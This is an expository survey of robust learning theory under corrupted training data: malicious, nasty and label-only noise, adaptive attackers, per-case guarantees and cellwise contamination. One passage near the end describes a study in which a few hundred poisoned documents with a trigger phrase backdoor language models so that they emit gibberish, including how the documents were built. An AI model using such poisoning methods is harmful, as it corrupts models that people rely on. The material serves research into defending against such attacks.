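Searching for the best rule can take too long. Blanc and colleagues note that, with unlimited computing time, brute-force search handles malicious noise for every class that is learnable from clean data, so the open questions mostly concern fast algorithms. Kearns and Li showed how to make any fast algorithm for clean data tolerate a little malicious noise. If the algorithm needs s rows, their procedure runs it on many separate batches of s rows, in the hope that at least one batch is clean. It then tests the resulting rules on further noisy rows and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. If s is 1,000 and the noise rate is 0.7 percent, a batch contains seven corrupted rows on average, but about one batch in a thousand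 is clean. The procedure tolerates noise rates on the order of ln(s)/s, as long as they stay below ε/8, so that the test can recognize a good rule.

For some concept classes, a fast algorithm probably cannot tolerate corruption rates near the limit. Kearns and Li proved that a fast algorithm that learns conjunctions at rates close to that limit, and outputs a conjunction, would also yield better approximations for set cover, the standard hard problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

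### Separate sources of positive and negative rows

In Kearns and Li's original setting, the learner requests positive and negative rows from separate sources that fail at the same rate r, and it aims to keep its error on the worse class low. The limit on r is again ε/(1 + ε), but the proof needs four inputs. One is positive under both possible true labelings and makes up 1 − ε of the positives, and another is negative under both and makes up 1 − ε of the negatives. The other two, u and w, are the rare positive and the rare negative under one labeling and swap labels under the other. When a request for a positive fails, the attacker returns whichever of u and w is really negative, and when a request for a negative fails, it returns the one that is really positive. At r = ε/(1 + ε), both sources return u and w equally often under either labeling. A fixed rule that mislabels either one has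 an error of ε in at least one class.

Two separate sources restrict the attacker more than a single table does. At a rate of 10 percent, the attacker can corrupt only about 10 percent of the negative rows, rather than the 31 percent in the earlier example. This restriction also allows a guarantee for both classes at once. If r is below ε/4 and the sample is large enough, any rule that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the rows from each source has an error below ε in each class. For conjunctions of up to ten features, a target error of 10 percent and a confidence of 95 percent, Kearns and Li's bound is about 3,500 rows from each source.

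Some algorithms use only one of the two sources, and they tolerate much less noise. Valiant's 1985 algorithm for conjunctions, for example, learns from positive rows alone. Suppose there are 11 features and the true rule is "feature j is present" for an unknown j. Most positive rows have all 11 features, but 10 percent lack exactly one feature other than j, 1 percent for each such feature. Whenever the attacker can replace a row, it returns one that lacks only feature j. At a noise rate of about 1 percent, all 11 kinds of incomplete row appear equally often, and the learner cannot identify the false one.

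A learner that rejects all 11 incomplete cases misses 10 percent of the positives, which is too many. If it accepts some of them, it may accept the false one, and if every negative case looks like that one, it gets all negatives wrong. For conjunctions of n features, Kearns and Li derived a limit of ε/(n − 1) for learners that use only positives or only negatives. The theorem holds only if the permitted failure probability δ is small enough, because otherwise a learner could accept one incomplete case at random and be wrong only one time in 11. Valiant's algorithm reaches this limit up to a constant factor.

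For rules that depend only on how many features are present, learning from both classes can raise the tolerable corruption rate. A learner that sees only one class tolerates a rate below ε/(n − 1). With both classes, it can compare how often each number of features occurs among positives and among negatives, and this simple vote tolerates a rate of ε/8. With 100 features and a target error of 10 percent, the tolerable rate rises from below about 0.1 percent to at least 1.25 percent.

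### Predictions that toss a coin

These limits all assume that the learner gives one fixed answer for each case. In the two-case proof, it could instead predict v by tossing a fair coin. It would then be wrong on v half the time under either truth, so its error would be ε/2 instead of possibly ε. No other prediction has a lower worst-case error, because the chances of being wrong on v under the two truths add up to 1.

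Coin tosses therefore halve the unavoidable error to ½ · r/(1 − r). The tolerable rate for a target of ε rises to

r = 2ε/(1 + 2ε),

or 16.7 percent for a target of 10 percent. Kearns and Li remarked that all their results also hold for rules that toss coins, but this cannot be right for their main limit. In their four-case example, a coin toss on u and w gives an error of only ε/2 in each class.

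This is harder to achieve for a whole class of rules, because the learner does not know which cases the attacker has disputed. *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1999) proves the limit and shows how to approach it with a sample larger than the number of possible cases, so that the learner can more or less memorize the answers. With a sample of realistic size, the paper's method reduces the error only to six sevenths of a fixed rule's, so a target error of 10 percent allows a corruption rate of 10.4 percent.

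Blanc (2026) closed this gap in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. The algorithm cannot identify the clean rows, but the true rule fits all of them. The algorithm therefore searches for prediction probabilities with low error on every large group of rows that some rule in the class fits perfectly. The clean rows are one of these groups, so the error on them is low too.

Blanc proves that such probabilities always exist by treating the search as a game in which the learner chooses the probabilities and an opponent chooses the true rule. By the minimax theorem, a single choice of probabilities works well against every rule if the learner can find a good choice for each known random mixture of rules. This second condition is much easier to prove. The resulting predictor mixes majority votes, each among at most seven rules from the class. Blanc shows that a mixture of single rules is not enough.

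The algorithm needs on the order of d/a² rows to come within a of the optimal error. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures the richness of a class by the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. The algorithm also has to run empirical risk minimization on the order of 1/a times, so it is fast only for classes where that step is fast.

Tossing a coin helps only if individual cases have a noticeable probability, as v does in the proof. If the attacker's disputes are spread over thousands of rare cases, the learner can toss the coin once for each case in advance and keep the answers. About half of them will be right, so this fixed rule has nearly the same error as tossing a new coin for every prediction. Blanc adds that in practice a learner could usually just memorize the labels of very common cases.

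### An attacker who can change only labels

Malicious noise lets the attacker change both the features and the label without limit, but changing the features is enough to produce the low threshold. Kearns and Li's attacker changes only features, and the threshold is still ε/(1 + ε).

The reverse restriction, malicious label-only noise, has a very different effect. The same coin decides which rows the attacker can reach, but the attacker may only keep or flip their labels. In the two-case example with 1,100 rows and a rate of 1/11, about 110 rows show case v, and the attacker can reach about ten of them. Flipping those ten labels leaves v with 100 correct labels and ten wrong ones. The other 90 rows the attacker reaches show u, and it cannot turn them into copies of v.

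Diochnos presents a theorem, credited to Sloan, that empirical risk minimization tolerates this noise at any rate below one half. The proof compares the attacker's table with an imaginary one in which every reachable label is wrong:

1. In the imaginary table, each label is wrong with probability r, independently of the others. This is ordinary random label noise. With enough rows, the true rule has fewer disagreements than every rule with an error of ε or more, with probability at least 1 − δ.
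2. The real table differs from the imaginary one only where the attacker left a reachable label correct. One can therefore turn the imaginary table into the real one by restoring these labels one at a time.
3. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the true rule's count. A bad rule's count goes down by one if it predicts that label correctly and up by one if it does not. The true rule's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two.

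The true rule still beats every bad rule in the real table, so the learner cannot pick a bad one. Step 3 holds however the attacker chooses which labels to flip and whatever it knows about earlier rows. Under this guarantee, the attacker's best strategy is therefore to flip every reachable label, and choosing each label deliberately achieves no more than chance.

For a finite class of N rules and a known upper bound b on the noise rate, the theorem requires

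2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2b)²)

rows. With the conjunctions of up to ten features, a target of 10 percent and a confidence of 95 percent, this is about 4,400 rows at a noise rate of 9 percent and about 73,000 at 40 percent. Under full malicious noise, no number of rows would be enough at 40 percent.

This result requires examples from both classes. In a table with only positive labels, a wrong label means that a negative case has been included as a positive, and the learner has no rows labeled negative to compare it with. Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(n − 1) for conjunctions learned from one class therefore also holds for random label errors.

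### Assumptions about the clean data

A learner may tolerate a corruption rate above ε/(1 + ε) if the clean data cannot contain a disputed case with probability ε. Most work on this concerns linear classifiers, also called halfspaces. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) compares the rates that fast algorithms tolerate under different assumptions.

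| Assumption about the clean rows | Tolerable rate, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| None | ε/n for n features |
| Margin γ: no row lies closer than γ to the true boundary | εγ√(log(1/γ)) |
| One log-concave cloud, centered and equally spread in all directions | ε |
| Margin and a mixture of log-concave clouds, plain support vector machine | γ |
| Margin and a mixture of log-concave clouds, Shen's algorithm | A constant |

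Log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian, have a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. The constant in the last row does not depend on ε, so the learner can aim for arbitrarily high accuracy at the same noise rate.

Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extend this to linear rules that use only s of the n features. They make two assumptions:

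- Every clean row lies at least γ from the true boundary, where γ is at least 8(ln(1/ε) + 1)/√n.
- The clean feature values come in equal shares from at most 64 log-concave clouds. Each cloud has its center within 2γ of the origin and a standard deviation of at most 1/√n in every direction.

Under these conditions, their algorithm tolerates any malicious noise rate up to 2⁻²⁸. It needs on the order of s² log⁵ n rows, apart from factors that depend on ε and δ. In Shen's earlier theorem, the number of rows grows at least in proportion to n. With the theorem's stated constants, it exceeds five trillion for 1,000 features and a target of 10 percent.

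The assumptions rule out a small disputed group. A boundary that split a small part from one of the clouds would pass close to many clean rows, violating the margin assumption. Two possible true labelings of the same clouds can therefore differ only on whole clouds, each of which holds at least 1/64 of the cases, however small ε is.

The algorithm first gives each row a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted data do not vary too much in any direction that matters for a sparse rule. Rows far from all the others get low weights. The algorithm then minimizes the weighted hinge loss, and the weights keep a distant corrupted row from dominating this loss. Most clean rows have many clean neighbors. If the solution misclassified such a row, the combined influence of these neighbors on the solution would outweigh that of the corrupted rows and correct the error.

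The guarantee is weak in practice because the constant noise rate it tolerates is only 2⁻²⁸, or about one row in 268 million. This exceeds the general limit of ε/(1 + ε) only if the target error is below about four in a billion. Zeng and Shen say that a more careful proof would allow a rate of 2⁻⁹/k² for k clouds, which is about 0.05 percent for two. The margin condition also requires the classes to be extremely well separated. For a target error of 10 percent, every clean row's distance from the boundary must be at least 26 times the largest standard deviation a cloud may have. Shen writes that it is largely unknown how far such conditions can be relaxed, and that this method cannot bring the tolerable rate close to one half.

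## Arbitrary replacement of rows the attacker selects

An intruder who can read a database before altering it can corrupt the rows that matter most to the learner, rather than only rows exposed by chance. This choice roughly halves the share of corrupted rows that a learner with unlimited computing time can tolerate, and it lowers that share far more for some fast algorithms.

### Nasty noise and fixed budgets

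Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002. The attacker sees the whole clean table, picks rows and replaces their contents with any values. In the definition that Blanc and colleagues use, the number of replaced rows must follow the same binomial distribution across tables as under malicious noise at rate r. The attacker can still make this number depend on the data, for example by replacing more rows in tables where extra corruption does the most damage. A fixed budget is simpler because it limits the attacker to a fraction r of the rows in every table.

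Under nasty noise, unlike malicious noise, the attacker can choose which clean rows disappear, and so can create contradictions by corrupting a smaller share of the table. Suppose 1,000 rows contain case u 900 times and case v 100 times, and the two possible truths differ only on v. The attacker relabels 50 of the v rows, so that v carries each label 50 times, which changes 5 percent of the table. Under malicious noise, the attacker had to add a false copy of v for every correct one, so the same confusion took 100 of 1,100 rows, or 9.1 percent.

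### The factor of two

Empirical risk minimization with the 0-1 loss limits the damage as follows. The true rule fits every clean row, so it disagrees with at most a fraction r of the corrupted table. The learner picks a rule that disagrees with no more rows than that. Restoring the original rows changes a fraction r of the table, which adds at most r to this rule's disagreements. Its error on the clean table is therefore at most

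r + r = 2r.

With enough rows, its error on new cases is barely higher. In the example with u and v, corrupting 5 percent of the rows left the learner guessing on 10 percent of the cases, so a learner that gives fixed answers cannot guarantee a lower error.

| Share of rows corrupted | Lowest error to guarantee if chance selects the rows, r/(1 − r) | Lowest error to guarantee if the attacker selects them, 2r |
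|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 25% | 33.3% | 50% |

A target accuracy of ε therefore requires a budget below ε/2, whereas the limit for malicious noise is ε/(1 + ε).

The difference comes from the clean rows that survive. Under malicious noise they are still a random sample, so a bad rule makes mistakes on them at its full rate. An attacker with a budget can replace the rows that the bad rule gets wrong, so each replacement removes evidence for the true rule and adds evidence against it. The bound of 2r applies to the overall error, and protecting a small class requires separate budgets for positives and negatives.

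### Treating a random rate as a budget

A guarantee for a budget also covers malicious noise if the table is large enough, because the share of randomly selected rows then stays close to the rate r. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this share reaches r + a in a table with m rows is at most

exp(−2ma²).

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) states as a lemma that if the training set has at least ln(2/δ)/a² rows, an attacker with malicious noise at rate r stays within a budget of r + a with probability at least 1 − δ.

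For a margin of one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, the lemma requires about 37,000 rows. Applying the inequality directly reduces this to about 15,000. In a table with 100 rows and a rate of 10 percent, the same inequality gives a margin of 12 points, so the budget would have to be 22 rows. An exact binomial calculation gives a budget of 15 rows. With 10,000 rows, the inequality's margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

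The conversion works in only one direction, because a guarantee for randomly selected rows does not cover an attacker who picks them. The conversion also gives a loose bound. With malicious noise at a rate of 10 percent, a learner can keep its error near 11.1 percent, but the budget guarantee only limits it to a little over 20 percent.

### Chosen label flips and random label flips

An attacker that can change only labels benefits even more from selecting the rows, because random label errors at any rate below one half are harmless in a large enough table. Diochnos gives numbers for the difference in an example where the learner takes a majority vote among strings with the same number of 1s.

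Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits, all strings are equally likely, the table has 1 million rows and the target error is 10 percent. The largest group, with exactly 5,000 ones, holds about 0.8 percent of the cases, and the neighboring groups are almost as large. The 13 groups with 4,994 to 5,006 ones together hold 10.3 percent. Each has about 8,000 rows in the table, and the attacker flips just over half of the labels in each. This takes about 52,000 flips, which is within a budget of 5.5 percent. The majority label is now wrong in all 13 groups, so the learner's error is 10.3 percent, above the target. The strings have to be long so that each group is small and the attacker can choose groups that hold only slightly more than 10 percent of the cases.

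If every label flips at random with probability 40 percent, each of the 13 groups has about 3,200 wrong labels, with a standard deviation of 44. A group would need 4,000 wrong labels to lose the vote, which is 18 standard deviations above the mean.

In general, if labels flip at random at rate r, a rule with error e on clean cases disagrees with an expected share

r + (1 − 2r)e

of the rows. At a rate of 40 percent, the true rule disagrees with 40 percent of the rows, and the rule that is wrong on the 13 groups disagrees with 42.1 percent. Random flips shrink the gap between the two rules, but they never reverse the order. Most of them are also wasted, because only rows on which the two rules differ affect the comparison. Of 55,000 random flips, only about 5,700 would land in the 13 groups.

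Another learning method would not solve the problem. If the attacker flips a random half of the labels in each of the 13 groups, the resulting table is just as likely to have come from the opposite true labels in those groups, so no learner can tell which labels are correct.

### Fast algorithms that must work for every distribution

Brute-force search handles nasty noise as well as malicious noise, so Blanc and colleagues studied fast algorithms, whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of features and the other parameters.

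Their first theorem concerns algorithms that must succeed whatever the distribution of the clean cases. Suppose a fast algorithm learns a class with error ε under malicious noise at rate r. Then there is also a fast algorithm that learns the class under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of at most

1.01 × (ε(1 − r) + r).

If ε is the best possible value for malicious noise, r/(1 − r), this comes to 1.01 × 2r, so the conversion adds almost nothing to the error beyond the unavoidable factor of two. The new algorithm may use randomness when it predicts, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether this could reduce the error further.

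The main idea of the proof is that removing rows amounts to changing the distribution. In the example with 1,000 rows, the attacker removes 50 of the 100 rows that show v. The remaining 950 clean rows look like a sample from a different clean distribution, in which v makes up 5.3 percent of the cases. The 50 false rows are then ordinary malicious noise. An algorithm that works for every distribution also works for this one, so its error there is at most ε. It may also get all the removed cases wrong, which make up a fraction r of the original distribution. Its total error is therefore at most ε(1 − r) + r, which in the example is 0.053 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 10 percent.

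This argument covers an attacker who changes the distribution before anyone draws the table, but a nasty attacker sees the table before corrupting it. To handle a nasty attacker, the new algorithm collects a much larger table and runs the old algorithm on a random part of it.

The usual way to make a learner more reliable is to run it on several separate batches of data and keep the rule that does best on a further batch. This can fail against a nasty attacker, who sees all the batches together and can coordinate changes across them. The learner's failures are then no longer independent, and the further batch is no longer a fair test of the rules. Blanc and colleagues give an example of this failure and construct another procedure that works. The number of rows it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted failure probability.

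The theorem extends older results to nasty noise, including a version of Kearns and Li's batch method. For an algorithm that needs s clean rows, this version tolerates a rate on the order of ln(s)/s. Previously, there was only the simple observation that an attacker with a rate far below 1/s will probably not corrupt any of the sample's rows.

### A known distribution and a hidden key

The proof fails for algorithms designed for a single known distribution, because removing rows changes the distribution and their guarantees don't cover the new one. Blanc and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large for such algorithms. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on at least their existence.

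When all combinations of features are equally likely, there is a class of rules that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no fast algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/1,000. Such a class and rate exist for any factor in place of 1,000.

Each rule in this class encodes a secret key. On one part of the inputs, the labels give the bits of a long binary codeword, with each bit repeated across many inputs. On the rest, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The codeword and a short extra parameter together determine the key. A learner can therefore predict every label if it recovers the codeword, but otherwise it can only guess the labels on the second part.

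A malicious attacker can add rows that give the wrong value for a bit, but correct rows for the same bit remain. The conflicting values reveal the tampering, so the learner treats the bit as unknown. A nasty attacker can replace all the correct rows with wrong ones, so the learner has no conflicting values from which to detect the change.

Blanc and colleagues exploit this difference by using only codewords with very few 1s. A nasty attacker can turn every 1 into a 0 by changing only a few bits, so the learner sees a string of 0s whatever the key is. A malicious attacker that contradicted only the 1s would reveal where they are, so it would also have to contradict a large share of the 0s to hide them. Even when many bits are unknown, the code lets the learner narrow the codeword down to a short list and test each candidate on the second part of the data. The gap between the two noise rates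 grows as the 1s become rarer.

Blanc and colleagues built this class for the proof and call it artificial. Whether any natural class behaves the same way is an open question.

### Learners that ignore contradictions

In the class with the hidden key, the learner succeeds because it treats pairs of rows with identical features and opposite labels as evidence of tampering. Many ordinary algorithms do not use this evidence. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm ignores contradictory examples if adding such a pair does not change its output.

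Empirical risk minimization with the 0-1 loss has this property, since every rule gets exactly one of the two rows wrong. So do algorithms that rely only on averages of some function of the features multiplied by the label, because the two rows cancel out. The hinge loss lacks it. A contradictory pair adds 2 to the total loss if the score h(x) is between −1 and 1, but 1 + |h(x)| otherwise, so it pushes the classifier toward scores of smaller magnitude at that point.

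For algorithms that ignore contradictions, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by a factor of at most about two, even when the distribution is known. If such an algorithm is fast and succeeds under malicious noise at rate r, it can be converted into a fast algorithm that succeeds under nasty noise at rate cr, for any constant c below 1/2. This is because a malicious attacker can imitate a nasty one by using two rows for each replacement. The attacker adds one row that contradicts the clean row it wants to remove, which makes the algorithm ignore both, and then adds the false row.

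The factor of two is necessary if one-way functions exist. The proof again uses a hidden key. For example, suppose 1,100 of 100,000 rows reveal the key. A nasty attacker at a rate of 0.6 percent can change about 600 rows. Changing 550 of the revealing rows is enough to make half of them contradict the other half, which erases all information about the key. A malicious attacker at a rate of 1 percent controls about 1,000 rows, but about 1,089 correct revealing rows remain. These still outnumber the false ones, and a suitable code can recover the key from this small majority.

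### Attackers who cannot see the table

Attackers also differ in what they know when they corrupt the data. *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (Mukhoty, Dey and Kar, 2022) separates the choice of which labels to corrupt from the choice of their new values. An oblivious attacker makes both choices without seeing the data. A partially adaptive attacker chooses which labels to corrupt without seeing the data, but sees everything before choosing the new values. A fully adaptive attacker sees everything before making either choice.

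Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that on finite domains a learner who collects more data can remove the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the table. Their oblivious attacker changes the distribution before anyone draws the rows. Suppose an algorithm that needs s rows tolerates this attacker. The learner collects a larger number m of rows, an adaptive attacker corrupts the same fraction of them, and the learner runs the algorithm on s rows picked at random. The attacker can exploit coincidences in the full table, but it does not know which rows the algorithm will use.

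The proof requires m to be on the order of

s⁴(ln c)²/a⁴.

Here c is the largest number of different values a row can have after corruption, and a is the permitted change in the probability of success. If the attacker can only flip a label, c is 2, and the size of the domain does not matter. If the attacker can replace whole rows, c is the number of possible rows.

The running time stays polynomial, but the upper bound on the number of rows is very large. With label flips and a permitted change of 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 5 quadrillion rows for an algorithm that otherwise needs 1,000, before any constant factor. The actual number may be smaller, but Blanc and Valiant show that some tasks do require polynomially more data.

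One such task is to estimate how many different items a source contains when all of them are equally likely. If there are a million items, 3,000 draws contain four or five repeats on average, and this count gives a rough estimate of the number of items. An adaptive attacker who can only delete rows can remove the repeats, so that the sample looks as if it came from a source with many more items, but an oblivious one does not know which draws will repeat. The adaptive attacker therefore raises the number of draws the learner needs from roughly the square root of the number of possible items to roughly that number itself. On infinite domains the equivalence can fail altogether. Blanc and Valiant cite a later result on a learning task that is solvable with a finite sample if an oblivious attacker adds rows, but not if an adaptive one does.

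At a fixed sample size, seeing the data can help an attacker considerably. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves that an attacker who sees the training rows is stronger than one who knows only the distribution they come from. The proof is for the LASSO, a regression method that selects features by setting the weights of the others to zero. The attacker adds a fixed number of rows of limited size and wins if the set of selected features changes. In some of the paper's experiments, even an attacker who knew 20 percent of the rows did little better than one who knew none.

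Deng and colleagues conclude that keeping training data secret can protect a model, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy adds little robustness. The two results are compatible because Blanc and Valiant let the learner collect far more data, whereas Deng and colleagues compare attacks on the same learner with the same number of rows. Secrecy may well be worthwhile when the number of rows is fixed.

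### Attacks on one chosen case

So far, the attacker has tried to raise the overall error rate. A seller who wants a filter to accept one particular fake review has a narrower goal and can use every row they are allowed to replace to achieve it. The learner does not know which case the attacker is targeting, so it has to protect all of them.

Balcan and colleagues designed a learner that attaches a guarantee to each prediction. For a test case x, it outputs a label and a budget. The label is correct as long as the attacker stayed within that budget and the true rule is in the class of rules the learner considers. To find the budget, the learner fits the table twice, once with only the rules that label x positive and once with only those that label it negative.

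Suppose the table has 1,000 rows. The best rule that labels x positive fails to match 12 of them, and the best rule that labels x negative fails to match 60. If the true label of x were negative, the attacker would have had to change at least 60 rows. The learner therefore predicts "positive" and guarantees that prediction against attacks on up to 59 rows, or 5.9 percent of the table. If the two counts are equal, it gives no guarantee. An attacker who stays within the stated budget can make the learner withhold guarantees but cannot make a guaranteed prediction wrong.

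The factor of two also appears in the condition that determines which cases an attacker with budget r can target. Suppose some rule in the class gives x the wrong label but differs from the true rule on at most a fraction 2r of the clean rows. The attacker can relabel half of the rows where the two rules differ. The resulting table is equally far from both rules, so no learner can guarantee either label for x. If no such rule exists, Balcan and colleagues' learner guarantees the correct label whatever the attacker does within its budget. No learner whose guarantees hold for every table can protect more cases.

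This protection covers fewer cases than the bound on the overall error might suggest. For linear rules with n features and cases spread evenly over a ball, the share of cases without a guarantee is at most

π√n(2r + a),

where a is a small allowance for sampling error. With nine features, 1 percent of the rows poisoned and an allowance of 0.1 percent, this comes to just under 20 percent, so the learner can vouch for more than 80 percent of the cases. The same attack can push the overall error of empirical risk minimization to only about 2 percent. An attacker cannot make the learner fail on all of the remaining 20 percent at once, but it may be able to pick any one of them. With 100 features, the bound on the unprotected share rises to 66 percent.

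A weaker guarantee is only that the attacker could not have changed the prediction. Balcan and colleagues describe a method by Levine and Feizi that splits the training data into portions, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned row affects only one portion. If the vote is 160 to 90, an attacker would need to poison at least 35 portions to produce a tie, so up to 34 poisoned rows cannot change the result. The prediction may still be wrong, since even a classifier that labels everything negative meets this guarantee under any attack.

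### A fraction or a count

The voting guarantee limits the number of poisoned rows, while the bound of 2r limits their share of the table, so the two limits diverge as the table grows. Mukhoty and colleagues note that earlier methods for a family of regression models tolerated on the order of √n corrupted labels in a table of n rows. Ignoring constants, that is 100 labels (1 percent) in a table of 10,000 rows and 1,000 labels (0.1 percent) in a table of a million. Their method tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted labels for least-squares regression, even against a fully adaptive attacker.

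The attacker's limit is better stated as a fraction of the rows when the attacker controls a fixed share of the sources, such as one hospital in 20, because the number of rows they contribute grows with the table. A count is better when the attacker can plant a certain number of web pages but can't influence how much other text a company collects.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the second situation on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or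 500 poisoned documents into this text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a fixed trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in random tokens.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not reliably with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. If the attack had required a constant fraction of the training data, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed more than 5,000. The team found a similar pattern when it poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. However, producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless goal, and the experiment did not settle whether a near-constant number of documents would also be enough for more complex behavior or much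 larger models.

The theory of chosen test cases may explain why the amount of clean text mattered so little. To change the label of a case that makes up 10 percent of the clean rows, an attacker has to outnumber those rows, so the attacker needs more corrupted rows as the table grows. If a trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, there are no clean rows to outnumber. A model that behaves normally except after the trigger fits the clean data perfectly, so more clean data of the same kind gives no evidence against it. A bound of 2r on the overall error would not rule out such an attack either, because that error is averaged over ordinary cases, which almost never contain the trigger.

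## Deliberate corruption of individual entries and features

An intruder who controls one sensor can alter one value in every row of a table and leave all the other values correct. A guarantee that assumes a limit on the number of corrupted rows doesn't cover this attack, which reaches every row. To cover it, a guarantee must instead assume a limit on the number of corrupted values or features.

### How few values it takes to touch most rows

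Suppose corruption hits each of a row's n features independently with probability p. The row escapes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected share of rows with at least one corrupted value is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 10 features, corrupting 5 percent of the values affects 40 percent of the rows, and corrupting 7 percent affects more than half. With 100 features, corrupting 1 percent of the values affects 63 percent of the rows.

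An attacker who chooses which values to corrupt can pick each one from a different row. In a table with 1,000 rows and 10 features, corrupting 5 percent of the values this way changes 500 values and affects 500 rows. Corrupting the same number of values at random would affect about 400 rows, and replacing whole rows would affect 50.

Guarantees based on the share of corrupted rows can fail even when an attacker changes few values. Under nasty noise, no learner can guarantee an error below 50 percent once the attacker corrupts a quarter of the rows. In a table with 10 features, the attacker can do this by changing one value in each of those rows, or 2.5 percent of all values.

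Learning may still be possible when the guarantee lapses. In the row model, the attacker controls every value in a row it touches, including the label, and this assumption is too pessimistic if nine of the row's ten values are still correct. The row model is more pessimistic than the entry model for the same number of touched rows, but the entry model is more pessimistic for the same share of changed values, because its attacker can corrupt whole rows, spread the changes across many rows or put them all in one column. The row model fits faults that always destroy complete records, since 5 percent of the values are then 5 percent of the rows.

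### Why standard robust estimators fail

Statisticians call isolated bad values cellwise contamination. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues, 2009) studies how it affects estimates of the center of multivariate data. In the paper's model, cells go bad at random, independently in each column, and the new values can be anything. The paper examines the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the median of a single column, it is 50 percent.

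Many robust estimators for data with several columns search for outlying rows and give them little weight. They are also affine equivariant, which means that changing the coordinates changes the estimate in the corresponding way. For example, if we replaced the columns "height" and "weight" with two different weighted sums of them, the estimator would still find the same center.

This property is usually desirable, but it spreads cellwise errors. If 30 percent of the values in each of two columns are bad, a weighted sum of the columns is clean only in the 49 percent of rows where both values are clean. Most values in the new columns are therefore bad, and the estimator fails on them. It must give the corresponding answer for the original columns, so it fails on those too.

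With n columns, one can mix all of them, so that a single bad value spoils its entire row. An affine equivariant estimator that follows the majority of the rows then breaks down once more than half of the rows contain a bad value. Its breakdown point is therefore at most

1 − (1/2)^(1/n).

This is 29 percent for two columns, 13 percent for five, 7 percent for ten and less than 1 percent for 100.

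Alqallaf and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 rows and 15 columns, in which 15 percent of the values in each column were bad. At that rate, more than 90 percent of the rows contain at least one bad value. As the bad values moved further away, the errors of two standard robust estimators grew without limit, while the median of each column hardly changed.

Taking each column's median avoids the problem, but it does not account for rows whose values are unusual only in combination, such as a height of 190 centimeters with a weight of 45 kilograms. Alqallaf and colleagues suggest a compromise that applies an affine equivariant method to a few columns at a time. *Robust estimation of multivariate location and scatter* (2014) proposes marking suspicious cells as missing and then applying a robust estimator to the remaining data.

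### An attacker with a budget of values

In the cellwise model, the bad values fall at random. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the attacker inspect the table and choose which values to corrupt. It compares three budgets: a fraction ε of the rows, a fraction ρ of the values in each column, and a fraction α of all values, anywhere in the table.

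An attacker who can change a fraction α of all values in a dataset with n features can alter at most a fraction αn of the rows, so any guarantee that holds when that many rows are corrupted also holds against this attacker. The attacker can also replace a fraction α of the rows completely, so any impossibility result for that fraction of corrupted rows applies too. With 10 features and a budget of 1 percent of the values, the attacker is therefore at least as powerful as one who can replace 1 percent of the rows and at most as powerful as one who can replace 10 percent.

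To find out where, Liu and colleagues measure how many values an attacker must change to turn one distribution into another. They pair random rows x from the first distribution with random rows y from the second, in whatever way makes the paired rows agree most. The distance is the average share of values that still differ:

d_ENTRY = minimum over pairings of (1/n) · Σ P(xᵢ ≠ yᵢ).

The usual measure for row corruption, total variation distance, counts a whole row as different as soon as one value differs. Liu and colleagues compare it with entry distance, which counts individual values, using points spread evenly over a square. If an attacker moves three quarters of the points outside the square by changing only their horizontal coordinates, the total variation distance is 3/4. The entry distance is 3/8, because half of the values in the affected rows are still correct.

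An attacker can, with high probability, make large samples from two distributions indistinguishable if its budget exceeds twice the entry distance between them, but not if its budget is below a quarter of that distance. The budget needed to hide the difference between the distributions therefore equals the entry distance, up to a constant factor.

The table shows the resulting errors for estimating the mean of Gaussian data, up to constant factors. Liu and colleagues measure error with the Mahalanobis distance, which is expressed in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between features. The bounds apply when the attacker's budget is too small to spoil half of the rows.

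| Attacker's budget | No feature is redundant | Redundant features, with repair strength m |
|---|---|---|
| ε of the rows | ε | ε |
| ρ of the values in each column | Between ρ√n and ρn | At most ρn/m |
| α of all values | αn | αn/m |

Without redundancy among the n features, an attacker who can change any values can do as much harm as one who replaces n times as large a share of the rows, because it can make all its changes in one column. With 10 features, 1 percent of all values is 10 percent of one column, and 10 percent of all values is the entire column. If the entire column is corrupted, its original mean can't be estimated from the table.

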